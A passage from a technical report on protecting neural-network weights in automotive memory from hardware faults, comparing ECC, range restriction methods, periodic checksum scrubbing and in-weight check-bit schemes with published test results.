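LPDDR6 also adds alert signals and registers that let the chip report problems, according to Synopsys' *LPDDR6 Verification IP for AI, Automotive, HPC, and Mobile SoCs*. Steiner and colleagues had asked for something similar in LPDDR5. In the fault tree, however, double-bit errors contribute only 2 to 6 FIT after both codes are applied, so better reporting would help more in systems without an error-correcting code in the controller.

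None of these mechanisms reliably detects when a row decoder returns the wrong row with matching check bits. A carmaker that moves to LPDDR6 would therefore still need a controller that computes check bits from the address as well as the data, or another check on the weights.

### What does inline ECC cost?

Servers usually store the check bits in separate chips. Synopsys' *Error Correction Code (ECC) in DDR Memories* explains that this is inefficient with LPDDR because each channel has a fixed width of 16 bits. A code with 7 or 8 check bits would need a second 16-bit channel and leave about half of it unused. Designers therefore tend to choose inline ECC, which uses memory capacity and bandwidth.

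A tightly packed (72,64) code uses one ninth of the memory for check bits, or 11%, and a (272,256) code uses about 6%.

Inline ECC reduces bandwidth because the check bits require additional reads and writes. Micron states that DLEP increases bandwidth by 15% to 25% by removing these, which implies that inline ECC would take 13% to 20% of the bandwidth available without it. Micron's figure describes the benefit of its own product, and the loss in a particular car would depend on how its software accesses the memory.

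Protecting the weights with ECC should take little extra bandwidth. An accelerator that reads Apollo's 300 MB of convolution weights once for each of 30 images a second needs about 9 GB/s, and a (72,64) code adds 1.1 GB/s. Micron estimates that advanced vehicle computers need up to 300–500 GB/s. Weights also suit inline ECC because the accelerator can read them in long sequences, so one read of check bits serves several reads of data. The check bits would take a larger share of the total bandwidth in networks with billions of weights.

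To save bandwidth, a designer can in principle protect only part of the memory. According to JEDEC, LPDDR6 has a "carve-out" mode that reserves memory regions for critical tasks. Design & Reuse reports that a planned update will let data-centre customers choose how much capacity to give up for additional information, depending on the reliability they need. Camera images would be an obvious candidate for less protection, since the next image soon replaces them.

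It is unclear whether carmakers leave weights unprotected in this way. If they did, the on-die code would still correct single-bit errors in the array, but all larger errors would reach the network. With the fault-tree study's inputs, the rate of errors reaching the network would be about 690 FIT in every scenario, compared with 166 to 433 FIT when the controller has its own code. The controller would also be unable to detect a corrupted weight, so the corruption would not trigger a safe state.

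## How does range restriction work, and which errors get through it?

In range restriction, software replaces any intermediate value that falls outside the limits observed in fault-free runs. It checks only the size of these values, so it responds the same way whether a particle strike, a broken wordline driver or a miscorrection changed the weight. It therefore works well when a weight becomes enormous, but hardly at all when the intermediate values are wrong yet normal in size.

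### How developers set the limits

The best-known version is Ranger, which Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021) presented in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*. It takes four steps:

1. Developers run the trained network without faults on a sample of images and record the smallest and largest output of each activation layer. (An activation layer applies a simple function to every sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.)
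2. They store these two numbers as the layer's bounds, *low* and *high*.
3. After the layer, they insert an operation that replaces every value y with y′ = min(max(y, low), high).
4. They extend the bounds to later layers that only select or rearrange values. For example, a pooling layer may keep the largest of four neighbouring values, which can't exceed the maximum of the layer before it.

If *low* is 0 and *high* is 6, a value of 4 stays at 4 and a value of 10³⁷ becomes 6. The network still computes with a wrong number, but one of a size it normally handles.

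Developers only need to do the profiling once. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *FT2* that earlier methods use about 20% of the training data for profiling, which takes less than an hour for a typical vision network. They also report that range restriction slows convolutional networks by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues found that Ranger made eight networks 3 to 50 times more resilient without reducing their accuracy. Intel later included Ranger in OpenVINO, its software for running neural networks.

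Geissler and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues chose their thresholds for faults in activations. Clipping is much less effective against a wrong weight, which changes many of the values computed for every image.

### Why clipping doesn't undo a wrong weight

A convolution layer applies sets of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a grid of results called a feature map. If one of a filter's weights changes from 0.05 to 1.7 × 10³⁷, the error appears at every position in the feature map where that weight multiplies a nonzero value.

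The table shows four positions of one map, with invented numbers and bounds of 0 and 6. The last four rows show what different methods would pass to the next layer. For averaging, the layer's other maps are assumed to average 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 at these positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation that the weight multiplies | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
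| Correct output | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Output with the wrong weight | 5 × 10³⁶ | 0.4 | 1.9 × 10³⁷ | 3.4 × 10³⁷ |
| Clipping to the bound | 6 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Averaging the other maps | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Clipping sets three of the four positions to the highest value recorded during profiling. If the filter responds to vertical edges, the next layer receives the strongest possible signal for a vertical edge at those three positions.

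Zeroing replaces out-of-range values with 0, so the network loses one feature but receives no false signal. Developers often delete whole filters to make networks smaller, which suggests that a network can usually manage without one. (The method goes by the name Clipper, although it zeroes values and doesn't clip them to the bound.)

Geissler and colleagues compared clipping and zeroing with three methods of their own:

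- **Rescaling** maps the out-of-range values of a feature map linearly back into the permitted interval, which preserves their order. In the example, the order mostly reflects the activations that the corrupted weight multiplied. This is why position 4 gets the highest value, although its correct output is only 0.6.
- **Averaging** replaces each out-of-range value with the mean of the layer's healthy maps at the same position. A map counts as healthy if all its values are within the bounds.
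- **Backflip** estimates the value before the flip. Only the highest exponent bit can push a value above 2⁶⁴ times the upper bound, so the original must have been less than 2, and the method sets it to 0. It replaces a value between twice and 2⁶⁴ times the bound with 2, and one just above the bound with the bound itself.

They tested all five on three image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. For each test, they flipped one or ten random bits among the sign and exponent bits of the weights and ran 1,000 images through the network. The table gives the percentage of images that the network mislabelled because of the fault.

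| Method | ResNet-50, 1 flip | ResNet-50, 10 flips | VGG-16, 1 flip | VGG-16, 10 flips | AlexNet, 1 flip | AlexNet, 10 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 49.9 | 11.8 | 65.0 | 10.9 | 62.4 |
| Clipping (Ranger) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 53.5 | 5.0 | 54.9 |
| Zeroing (Clipper) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Backflip | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Averaging | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
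| Rescaling | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 1.6 | 21.1 |

When ten weights were wrong, clipping barely helped VGG-16 and AlexNet. In the same study, a single flip in an activation caused at most 0.3% wrong labels after clipping, so clipping works on the kind of fault for which Chen and colleagues set their thresholds. ResNet-50 may do better partly because its bounds are tighter. Its upper bounds were between 1 and 45, while those in VGG-16 were as high as 360 and those in AlexNet as high as 170.

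Zeroing and Backflip give the same results for weight faults because nearly all the harmful values are so large that Backflip also sets them to zero. Zeroing also requires little computation. In PyTorch, which Geissler and colleagues used, it takes three operations, while clipping takes one and rescaling takes the most.

The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. Each single-flip result comes from 500 flips spread over nine bits, so only about 56 hit the highest exponent bit. Even if none of those 56 changed a label, up to about 5% of such flips could still be harmful. The ten-flip tests include ten times as many of these flips, so the ResNet-50 result is more convincing.

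A further test used ResNet-50 on traffic-camera pictures. Geissler and colleagues counted a wrong label as safety-critical if it made the object seem less vulnerable, for instance if the network labelled a pedestrian as a car or background. One wrong weight caused critical mistakes in 2.8% of the images. Clipping reduced this to 0.3%, and zeroing to 0.0%.

### Infinities and undefined values

The percentages above leave out images for which the arithmetic produced an infinity or an undefined value (NaN, "not a number"). With ten wrong weights, this happened in 15% of ResNet-50's images. The restriction methods reduced it to 0.2%, but in VGG-16 and AlexNet the rates stayed at 22% and 26%.

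The range restriction formulas for clipping and zeroing pass NaN on unchanged, because comparing NaN with either bound returns false. A separate check can easily detect NaN, and Geissler and colleagues assume that the system then switches to a fallback or repeats the calculation. But if the cause is a wrong weight in DRAM, repeating the calculation produces the same NaN, so the car has to reload the weight first or use the fallback.

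### Using an out-of-range value as an alarm

Range restriction doesn't repair the weight, but a value outside the allowed range is also a sign that something is wrong, and the system can react to it.

To measure how reliable this sign is, Geissler and colleagues ran the classifiers without range restriction and flipped one random bit per image, this time chosen from all 32 bits of a weight. They made 100,000 flips in each network.

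| | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that pushed a value out of bounds | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| Flips that silently changed the label | 1.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Share of silent label changes that came with an alarm (recall) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Share of alarms with a changed label, leaving out infinities and NaN (precision) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

Flips of the highest exponent bit caused more than 99% of the silent label changes. One random flip in 32, or 3.1%, hits this bit, so most flips of the bit set off the alarm and most alarms came with a wrong label. Among flips that kept values within the bounds, only about 5 in 100,000 changed the label in ResNet-50, 7 in VGG-16 and 20 in AlexNet.

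These results are very good, but they depend on what counts as an error. A classifier gives a whole picture one label, and a moderate disturbance often leaves that label unchanged. A driving network can be slightly wrong in more ways. In Munir's tests, noisy weights distorted lane lines while the network still detected objects, and a classifier test can't reveal that kind of error.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a car than in these tests. Geissler and colleagues recorded the bounds from 143,000 ImageNet pictures and saw no alarms on 1,000 fault-free test images, but that only shows that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. At 30 images a second, a 0.3% rate would mean about five false alarms a minute. Low sun or heavy snow might also produce larger activations than the profiling images did, and zeroing them would erase a correct signal in an already difficult scene.

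Developers could widen the bounds to avoid this, but then more errors would stay inside them. They could also use the alarm only to trigger a check of the stored weights, so that a false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't change the output.

### Which errors stay within the bounds?

The next table shows how different faults in the weight of 0.05 change a single sum. It assumes that the weight multiplies an activation of 1, the other terms add up to 2, and the upper bound is 20, a plausible value for the classifiers above.

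| Fault | New weight | Sum (correct: 2.05) | Outside the bounds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit, bfloat16 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | yes |
| Highest exponent bit, FP16 | about 3,300 | about 3,300 | yes |
| Highest exponent bit, finer FP8 | 13 | 15 | no |
| Lower exponent bit, bfloat16 | 0.8 | 2.8 | no |
| Sign bit | −0.05 | 1.95 | no |
| Exponent bit that shrinks the weight, or an all-zero read | about 0 | 2.0 | no |
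| Highest bit, INT8 | −0.45 | 1.55 | no |

In the bfloat16 and 32-bit formats, errors that stay within the permitted range are mostly small. Geissler and colleagues saw no label changes from mantissa-bit flips. A single in-range error is therefore rarely dangerous, although Zhao and colleagues found some dangerous sign and exponent flips in OpenPilot.

Many moderate errors can add up to a large error that range restriction misses. Suppose a fault changes 100 weights in one filter by 0.5 each, in random directions, and each weight multiplies an activation of 1. The errors partly cancel, and their total is typically about 5. That is more than twice the correct sum in the example but still far below the bound of 20.

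Range restriction has less to offer in INT8 networks, mainly because one flip can change an INT8 weight by at most half of its range, so a single wrong weight rarely pushes a sum out of bounds. Many INT8 networks also store their activations as 8-bit numbers, on a scale that developers set from sample images in much the same way as Ranger's bounds. The accelerator already clips any value beyond the end of that scale, so adding Ranger would change little. Geissler and colleagues restrict their argument to formats with eight exponent bits, so a carmaker can't apply their 99.7% figure to an INT8 network.

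The bounds are also stored in memory, so faults can corrupt them too. In bfloat16, an upper bound of 45 has its highest exponent bit set to 1. If that bit flips, the bound falls to about 10⁻³⁷, and the protection suppresses almost the whole layer. The alarm would go off for every image, so the fault would be easy to notice. If the next exponent bit flips instead, the bound rises to about 8 × 10²⁰, and the layer loses most of its protection without any sign.

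ResNet-50 needs only about a hundred bounds, compared with 26 million weights, so a random fault is unlikely to hit a bound. The software could keep three copies of each bound and use the value that at least two copies share. Neither Geissler and colleagues' study nor the transformer study described next injected faults into the bounds.

### Object detectors with transformers

Transformers contain attention blocks, in which every part of the image can draw on information from other parts. The network scores how relevant the parts are to each other, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights and have no activation function afterwards, do most of the computation in these blocks.

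Ranger places its checks after activation layers such as ReLU, so it leaves the linear layers unchecked. Softmax can also hide an enormous value from a range check. If one score rises to 10³⁰, its softmax output becomes 1 and all the others become 0. These outputs are within the normal range, but the network now draws on a single part of the image.

*Global Clipper* (Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced "global" versions of clipping and zeroing, which also check the linear layers of the attention blocks. The researchers tested them on DINO-DETR, an object detector they had trained on two sets of driving images, KITTI and BDD100K. In each test, they flipped one sign or exponent bit for the duration of one image. The table gives the percentage of images in which the number of false or missed objects changed, or an infinity or NaN appeared.

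| Protection | KITTI, activation fault | KITTI, weight fault | BDD100K, activation fault | BDD100K, weight fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Clipping (Ranger) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Zeroing (Clipper) | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Global clipping | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Global zeroing (Global Clipper) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

The older methods had almost no effect on DINO-DETR. The global methods eliminated nearly all errors from activation faults, but left between one seventh and two fifths of the errors from weight faults.

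The usual accuracy score does not show these remaining errors. It is averaged over a whole dataset, which makes it a poor measure when one missed pedestrian matters. For KITTI, weight faults lowered average precision from 86.9 to 81.6. Global Clipper raised it to 87.0, but 1% of the images still had wrong detections.

The position of the checks mattered. In one experiment, Syed and colleagues injected faults into the first of the four linear layers in an attention block, which caused errors in 12% of the images. A check on that layer only reduced this to 11%. A check on the last layer of the block reduced it to 2%, and checks on the last two layers reduced it to 1%. Designers may therefore not need a check at every layer, but they have to find the right places for each type of network.

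The protection can do more harm than the fault, as it did in a second detector, Lite-DETR. Without protection, weight faults lowered its average precision on a general collection of photographs from 75.5 to 70.8. With zeroing, it fell to 55.8, and with the global version to 54.4. Replacing values outside the recorded bounds with zero probably destroyed information the network needed, because some of those values were correct.

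Syed and colleagues solved this with a hybrid that zeroes values after activation layers and clips them to the bound in the linear layers. It brought average precision back to 75.2 and reduced the share of faulty images from 7.2% to 1.8%. It isn't clear why the hybrid works, because ordinary zeroing also acts after the activation layers and lowered the detector's average precision by 20 points. A carmaker also has to test the protected network without faults, because the protection is active on every drive and memory faults are rare.

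### Why are language models harder to protect?

Some developers want to use vision-language models for driving. No published study appears to have tested range restriction on these models, so the closest evidence comes from language models, which use the same kind of transformer.

In language models, some activations are large even without a fault. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) gives an example from OPT-125M, a small language model. One of its activation channels reaches about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. The error that a wrong weight adds to a sum is the change in the weight multiplied by the activation:

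Δy = x × ΔW.

The same flip therefore does about 30 times as much damage in a weight that multiplies the large channel. When the researchers flipped random bits in the INT8 weights, the model rarely collapsed, and they traced the collapses they examined to weights connected to this channel.

Large normal values also make the bounds less useful. If a layer has one pair of bounds for all its channels and one channel normally reaches 6, the upper bound must be at least 6. Values in a channel that normally stays below 0.2 can then grow 30-fold without exceeding the bound. Separate bounds for each channel would be tighter but would require more profiling data and memory.

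Sun and colleagues tested Ranger, Global Clipper and a third method, MaxiMals, on language models. Across their models and tasks, an average of 2.08% of faults still led to a wrong answer with existing protection. They also identified two practical difficulties: recording the bounds took 4.7 to 217.5 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and developers often don't have the model's training data.

With bounds taken from other datasets, OPT-6.7B gave 1.09% to 1.81% fewer correct answers even without any faults. The test included only 50 questions, so the numbers are rough, but the direction is worrying. An unprotected model gave a wrong answer after 0.92% to 3.03% of single-bit faults. That risk arises only when a fault occurs, while badly chosen bounds can cause errors on any question, with or without a fault.

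FT2 records bounds while the model produces the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer, then widens these bounds and applies them to the rest of the answer. It clips out-of-bounds values to the bound instead of setting them to zero, because large values can be normal. It protects only layers whose output reaches the next linear layer without passing through an activation function or a scaling step, which can shrink an error. Over seven models, FT2 prevented about 93% of the wrong answers caused by faults and slowed the models by 3.4%. In one test with exponent flips in Llama2-7B, 0.19% of the faults caused a wrong answer with FT2, compared with 1.25% for Global Clipper, the best of the older methods.

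FT2 is poorly suited to catching wrong weights in DRAM. Sun and colleagues assume that ECC protects the memory and inject only brief faults in the calculation. A wrong weight would already be present during the first token, so FT2 would record the corrupted values and treat them as normal for the rest of the answer.

Researchers also disagree about how much a fault during the first token matters. FT2 relies on the finding that such faults have only a marginal effect. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found that the first token and the processing of the prompt before it are more vulnerable than later steps. They tested three models on 13 tasks and included faults in weights, which may explain some of the difference. They propose, among other things, generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This would catch a brief fault in the calculation, but not a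 wrong weight that stays in memory, because it would corrupt both copies in the same way.

### Which memory faults did the tests leave out?

The faults in these experiments are much simpler than those that get past ECC.

| Study | Location of the fault | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geissler and colleagues | weights or activations | one or ten random flips | all 1,000 test images for weights, one image for activations |
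| Syed and colleagues | weights or activations | one or ten flips | one image |
| Sun and colleagues | results of calculations | one or two flips | one calculation |

None of these studies scrambled a block of neighbouring bits, returned the contents of a wrong row or replaced weights with zeros. *ReaLM* (2025), another study of language models, leaves out memory faults on the grounds that ECC can deal with them. ECC repairs a single flipped bit in a stored weight, so the other studies mostly test errors that range restriction would rarely have to handle in a car with working ECC. Asgari Khoshouyeh's thesis *Structural coding* makes a similar criticism, arguing that existing protection for convolutional networks either has high overhead or fails against DRAM errors that corrupt many bits.

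We can only estimate how well range restriction would handle larger faults. If a broken wordline driver scrambles 32 neighbouring bits of bfloat16 weights, at least one weight usually becomes enormous, so range restriction should catch most of these cases. The fault would probably also affect many other words in the same row, which would make an alarm almost certain.

Zeroing might work quite well against a fault of this kind. A filter in the middle of ResNet-50 can have 2,304 weights (256 input maps with nine weights each). If the computer stores each filter's weights together, several hundred neighbouring wrong weights may belong to one or two filters, and the network would lose only one or two feature maps. An accelerator that stores the weights in a different order could spread the damage over many maps.

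In an INT8 network, the same fault would leave every weight within its normal range, so the software would probably not raise an alarm, whether it affected one word or thousands.

All-zero reads can get through range restriction in every number format. If the memory returns zeros for a whole layer, the sums contain only the constants that the network adds, which normally lie within the bounds. The network might then detect nothing in its input, and the range check would find no fault. Developers could add a check for layers with unusually low outputs, but Ranger's lower bound doesn't do this because it is typically zero after a ReLU.

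The effect of an addressing error depends on what the wrong row contains. If it holds weights from another layer, they are probably similar in size to the correct ones, so the sums may well stay within the bounds even though all of them are wrong. If it holds other data, huge values would soon appear and trigger the alarm, because about half of all random bit patterns have the highest bfloat16 exponent bit set.

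All-zero reads and wrong data are also the faults that ordinary ECC can't detect. In the LPDDR4 fault tree by Steiner and colleagues, they make up 28% to 79% of the memory failures left after both codes, depending on the scenario. Range restriction would add little protection against all-zero reads, and it would help against wrong data only when the values are large.

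## Can corrupted weights be found and repaired while the car is driving?

A network's weights don't change after the computer loads them, so software can compare them with a checksum or a clean copy at any time, and any difference is an error. The correct values are still in flash, so the computer can usually restore a wrong weight exactly. It is harder to find the error before it affects the car's driving.

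### A periodic check in numbers

Suppose the developers divide the weights into 4 KB blocks and compute a 32-bit CRC for each block when they build the network. The car keeps these checksums in flash and copies them to memory on the processor chip at start-up. During the drive, a background program reads each block in turn from DRAM, recomputes its CRC and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the program reloads the block from flash and reads it back to check that the repair worked.

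Apollo's 300 MB of convolution weights make about 73,000 blocks, and their checksums need only 290 KB. The time needed to check every block depends on how much memory bandwidth the check may use. The table assumes a 100 GB/s memory with 1% of its bandwidth, or 1 GB/s, available for the check. These figures don't describe a particular car.

| Network | Size of the weights | Full pass at 1 GB/s | Bandwidth for four passes a second |
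|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPilot, 32-bit | 23 MB | 0.02 s | 0.1 GB/s |
| Apollo, 32-bit | 300 MB | 0.3 s | 1.2 GB/s |
| Language model with 8 billion bfloat16 weights | 16 GB | 16 s | 64 GB/s |

In the worst case, a bit flips just after the program has checked its block, and the error lasts for a full pass. Apollo's networks could process nine images with the wrong weight in that time. Reloading one block should take less than a millisecond, so nearly all of the delay comes from detection.

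Qutub and colleagues estimated a critical time of half a second for persistent ghost objects. If that is the fault-tolerant time interval, the check is barely fast enough for Apollo, though a carmaker could halve the delay by doubling the bandwidth. A background check is not practical for the language model, because four passes a second would take up 64% of the assumed bandwidth.

### What does a periodic check find, and what does it miss?

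The check finds several errors that ordinary ECC accepts as valid:

- **Wrong rows.** The data come with matching check bits, but they don't match the checksum of the block that should be there.
- **All-zero reads.** A block of zeros has a different checksum from a block of weights.
- **Failed writes.** If the chip never stored part of the network at start-up, the first pass finds the old data.
- **Missed multi-bit errors.** A 32-bit CRC detects every error confined to 32 neighbouring bits, and misses only about one in 4 billion random errors of other sizes.

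A periodic check is much less effective against faults that come and go, which were common in the server data. Suppose a defect corrupts one read in ten. A program that reads each block every 0.3 seconds takes about three seconds on average to detect it. In that time, the network reads the same weights for 90 images and gets wrong values for about nine of them.

The program and the accelerator may also read different copies of the weights. If the processor reads a block from its cache, the program doesn't test the copy in DRAM. An accelerator that holds weights in its own buffer can keep using a wrong value after the program has repaired the copy in DRAM.

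The reference has to be independent of the memory under test. If the computer calculated the checksums from the DRAM copy at start-up, it would accept any error that occurred during loading as correct. A reference stored in the same DRAM as the weights could also fail with them.

If a broken cell or driver makes the block fail again after the reload, the software has to move the block to another part of the memory. A fault in the chip's interface would still affect the block there.

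The check also covers only the weights. In the LPDDR4 system that Steiner and colleagues modelled, Apollo's weights would occupy about 7% of the memory. The rest might hold camera images, tracked objects and program code, which need other protection.

### Checking the weights on every read

The accelerator already reads the weights for every or nearly every image. If it computes the checksum from the data as they arrive, the check needs almost no extra memory bandwidth and also catches errors that affect a single read.

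Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, propose a very small checksum for this purpose. It works on 8-bit integer weights:

1. The software divides each layer into groups, for example of 512 weights. It takes the members of a group from different parts of the layer, so neighbouring weights end up in different groups.
2. It adds up the weights in the group, after reversing the signs of some of them according to a secret key. The sum is M.
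3. It keeps two bits of M, which show whether M/128 and M/256, both rounded down, are odd or even.
4. Before the network uses the group, the software recomputes the two bits and compares them with a copy in on-chip memory.
5. If they differ, it sets all the weights in the group to zero.

Flipping a weight's highest bit changes M by 128, so it always changes the first of the two bits. Two such flips in one group either change M by 256, which changes the second bit, or cancel and go undetected.

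RADAR is a defence against deliberate attacks, and Li and colleagues tested it with the ten most harmful flips a search could find in ResNet-18. These reduced the share of correctly labelled images from 69.8% to 0.2%. RADAR detected more than nine of the ten flips on average and raised the share to 60.7% with groups of 512, or 66.3% with groups of 128. (The paper's abstract gives "above 69%", but its results table doesn't support this.) With groups of 512, the checksums took up 5.6 KB and slowed the network by 1.8%. A 13-bit CRC for each group needed 36.4 KB and slowed the network by about 10% in the same simulation.

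RADAR would do less well against random memory faults. A flip in any bit below the highest changes M by less than 128 and often leaves both check bits unchanged. If the sums are evenly spread, the method detects half of the flips in the second-highest bit, a quarter in the next, and about 25% of all single flips. The flips it misses mostly cause small changes. But if a fault replaces a whole group with random data, the two check bits still match a quarter of the time, whereas a 13-bit CRC would miss one case in 8,192. For a car computer with megabytes of on-chip memory, saving 31 KB hardly justifies the weaker detection, although the shorter computing time might.

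Setting a group to zero is also a poor response to a large fault. If the memory returns the wrong row for a whole layer, RADAR flags most of the groups and sets most of the layer to zero. Li and colleagues mention loading a clean copy or handing over to a second system instead, but consider both slow. In a car, it might work better to zero the group for the current image and reload a clean copy before the next.

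### Rebuilding weights without a clean copy

Some methods calculate the lost weights from other stored information. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) uses the equations that link a layer's input, weights and output. In a fully connected layer, for instance, the output is the input matrix multiplied by the weight matrix. If the software has the input, the correct output, and at least as many equations as unknown weights, it can solve for the weights.

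To detect errors, MILR generates a fixed pseudo-random input for each layer, runs the layer and compares part of the output with a stored value. To repair a layer, it uses a stored correct input and output to set up equations and solve for the weights. It can restore every weight in a fully connected layer this way. Large convolution layers have too few equations to solve for every weight, so MILR uses CRCs to locate the wrong weights and solves only for those.

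Ponader and colleagues tested three small image classifiers by flipping random bits, inverting all 32 bits of random weights, and replacing whole layers. On the network for handwritten digits, MILR restored 99.9% of the original accuracy even when one weight in 2,000 had all 32 bits inverted, an error that ECC can't repair.

However, MILR can restore only one faulty layer between two stored checkpoints. It found all the faulty layers in only 79% of the tests on the digit network and 65% on a small network for colour pictures, though the errors it missed had little effect on accuracy.

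The larger objection is the storage MILR needs.

| Network | Full backup copy | MILR's stored data | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.68 MB | 6.81 MB | 10 ms |
| Colour pictures, small | 2.79 MB | 1.51 MB | 18 ms |
| Colour pictures, large | 9.56 MB | 8.50 MB | 16 ms |

In two of the three networks, MILR needs about as much space as a second copy of the weights. A car already has such a copy in flash, and loading it restores the exact weights, while MILR's solutions contain rounding errors. Ponader and colleagues point out that a copy alone doesn't detect errors, but adding checksums solves that.

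MILR was designed mainly for encrypted memory, where a single uncorrected bit turns into many wrong bits when the processor decrypts the data. If a carmaker encrypts its networks to prevent theft, a single flip that gets past ECC could ruin several weights.

Asgari Khoshouyeh developed Structural Coding with researchers at the University of British Columbia and Intel to handle large DRAM faults. It is an error-correcting code implemented in software, and Schmedding and colleagues say it uses checksums and syndromes to correct the weights. Asgari Khoshouyeh claims an improvement of three orders of magnitude.

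A simple scheme shows why codes of this general kind can repair many wrong bits at once. Suppose the software divides a layer into 16 equal blocks and stores a seventeenth. Each bit of the seventeenth block records whether the bits at the same position in the other 16 include an odd number of 1s. If a CRC shows that one block is wrong, the software can reconstruct it from the other 16, however many of its bits are wrong. This uses about 6% more memory and avoids waiting to read from flash. It fails if two blocks are wrong, so the blocks should be stored in parts of the memory that don't fail together.

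### Copying only the important weights

The simplest way to repair a weight without flash is to keep three copies in DRAM and use the value that at least two of them share. Two extra copies of OpenPilot's convolution weights would take 46 MB. Schmedding and colleagues argue that full triplication either uses too much memory or slows the network too much. Their Aspis software therefore adds redundancy only for the weights with the highest importance scores. It is a library for PyTorch, a common neural network framework, and automates the ranking and protection. They assume soft errors in DRAM that flip one or more bits, at any position, in a convolution weight.

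If a developer stored only the top 1% of OpenPilot's weights in triplicate, the copies would take less than 0.5 MB. The copies would have to be in different rows, and preferably in different chips, because a broken wordline driver can corrupt everything it serves.

The weak point is the choice of which weights to copy. The importance score estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, so a very small weight tends to get a low score, even though flipping its highest exponent bit can make it enormous. The score was a useful guide in the simulated drives, but flips in random weights also caused some hazards, and most of those weights would have no copy.

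Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys, in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, measured the effect of flips directly by injecting about 2 million single-bit faults into each of four versions of ResNet-18. They then trained a classifier to predict which other bits were critical, and gave check bits only to weights with at least one critical bit. The memory this took implies that they protected about 72% of the weights in the 32-bit floating-point version and 5% in the 8-bit fixed-point version. Selective protection therefore saves much more memory with 8-bit numbers (70% compared with protecting every weight) than with floating point (11%), where a flip can make almost any weight huge.

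Traiola and colleagues' method corrects one wrong bit per weight, so it adds little in a car whose memory already has ECC. It also needs a list of the critical weights, which takes one bit per weight and must itself be protected.

### Check bits hidden in the weights

Some researchers avoid the extra memory by storing check bits inside the weights. In 2019, Guan, Ning and colleagues did this in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, relying on the rarity of large weights in 8-bit networks. In the nine networks they examined, at most 0.22% of the weights had a magnitude of 64 or more. The two highest bits of a weight between −64 and 63 are always equal, so one of them can hold a check bit.

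The method retrains the network so that in each group of eight weights only the last can be large. The other seven each have a spare bit, and these bits store the seven check bits of a (64,57) SEC-DED code. When the processor reads the group, it corrects any single-bit error and then restores the seven replaced bits by copying each weight's sign bit. The networks lost no noticeable accuracy, and the hardware needs only extra wiring around its existing ECC circuit.

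Guan and colleagues describe the protection as equal to that of the usual (72,64) code, which is true only for one or two wrong bits. Buch's formula gives 49% coverage of random multi-bit errors for the (64,57) code and 71.5% for the (72,64) code. All 64 odd syndromes of the (64,57) code belong to single-bit errors, so the decoder miscorrects every triple error.

Ko and colleagues compared two other methods of this type. Weight Nulling replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit and sets the weight to zero if the parity is wrong. It can't detect an even number of flips in a weight, and in the simulations it missed half of the faults that scrambled 16 neighbouring bits and three quarters of those that scrambled 32. Value-Aware Parity Insertion (VAPI) puts more check bits into 8-bit weights and can correct two wrong bits in 64. It detected nearly all of the large faults but could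 repair only 0.2% of those that affected 16 bits.

Raji and colleagues' 2025 method combines the two ideas but stores its check bits separately. It corrects one wrong bit in a weight and sets the weight to zero if two are wrong. The circuit takes up 47.5% more area, and SEC-DED gives no guarantee when a fault scrambles a whole weight. Raji and colleagues tested the method only on the small digit network, at extreme error rates.

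*Repair Brain Damage* (Lu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no check bits. It adjusts the weights slightly so that certain sums are always zero. In the paper's example, a layer has 256 rows of weights, and the last row equals the negative of the sum of the other 255. The layer's 256 outputs, before the activation function, then add up to zero for every image. If they don't, either a weight or the calculation is wrong. The software then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to search for the smallest total change to the weights that makes all the sums zero again.

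In a test on handwritten digits, the method maintained accuracy with up to 210 wrong weights out of about 200,000. It needs no extra weights, and detection takes only a few additions. But the optimisation is slower than ordinary decoding, and the errors in the test were moderate, typically around 2. An error of 10³⁷ would make every other term in the sums negligible. Because of rounding, the sums are also never exactly zero in practice, so the software needs a tolerance and misses errors below it.

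The method also can't detect a layer of zeros, because all the sums are still zero. Lu and colleagues point out that several layers can share the same constraints, which saves memory. Sharing them would make wrong rows harder to detect, since weights from another layer could pass the same test.

### RangeGuard: restoring the size of a value

Ko and colleagues take a different approach in RangeGuard, which doesn't try to restore the exact weight. It uses the check bits to remember roughly how large each value was. For a block of 256 bits that holds eight 32-bit values, it works like this:

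1. **Label.** On a write, the memory controller assigns each value to one of 16 ranges and notes the range's 4-bit label.
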